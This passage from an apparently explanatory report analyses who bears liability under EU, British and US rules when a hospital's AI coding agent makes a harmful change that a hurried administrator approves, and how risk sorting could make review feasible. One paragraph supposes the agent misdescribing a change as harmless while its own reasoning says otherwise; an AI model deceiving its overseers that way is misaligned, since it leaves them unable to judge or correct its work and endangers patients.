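| EU Product Liability Directive | Her mistake does not reduce the patient's claim | Outside the directive as a mere user | Liable if the agent is defective |
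| Directive 3000.09, by analogy | Must use appropriate care | Answers for how it authorised the work | Must test realistically and make controls clear |
| California SB 53 | None | None | Probably nothing to report |

The rules differ most on what her approval means. Under the logic of the British Act, a person who monitors every action is the driver, so the approval button makes her responsible. She would be protected if the hospital removed the button and had the agent ask for help only when it needed it, with enough notice. The AI Act instead treats her as a safeguard that others must make effective, and 72 seconds per change would be good evidence that they had not done so. Yet an agent that maintains software is not obviously in any of the Act's high-risk categories, even in a hospital, so those duties may never apply.

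The patient's claim against the developer would depend on whether the agent is defective. The developer could argue that nobody expects software to be right 20,000 times out of 20,000. The patient could reply, much as NHTSA did about Autopilot, that hurried approval was foreseeable and the design should have allowed for it. She could also sue the hospital for negligence under national law, and the number of approvals the hospital demanded would matter greatly in that case.

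Different facts could change most of these conclusions. If the agent had described the change as a harmless update while its own reasoning contradicted that description, the administrator would have had the authority to refuse the change but would have lacked the information needed to judge it. More of the blame would then fall on the developer, if investigators could obtain the transcript and the exact version of the model. SB 53 still might not require a report, because the agent would have deceived a customer rather than its developer.

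*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests finding such problems beforehand by interviewing the people around an agent, a method researchers have tried with 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance. Interviews could reveal, for example, that the administrator thinks the developer tests for dangerous changes, the developer thinks the hospital does, and the hospital thinks the administrator does, so nobody is testing for them.

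The hospital could also give her fewer changes to approve. Suppose a rule sorted the changes by risk, and the riskiest 40 each day contained 80% of the dangerous ones. She could study all 40 in six hours and 40 minutes. If she recognised every dangerous change she studied, one would get through about once in 250 working days instead of once in 57. She could carry out this duty, and whoever wrote the sorting rule would be accountable for the changes it let through unread.
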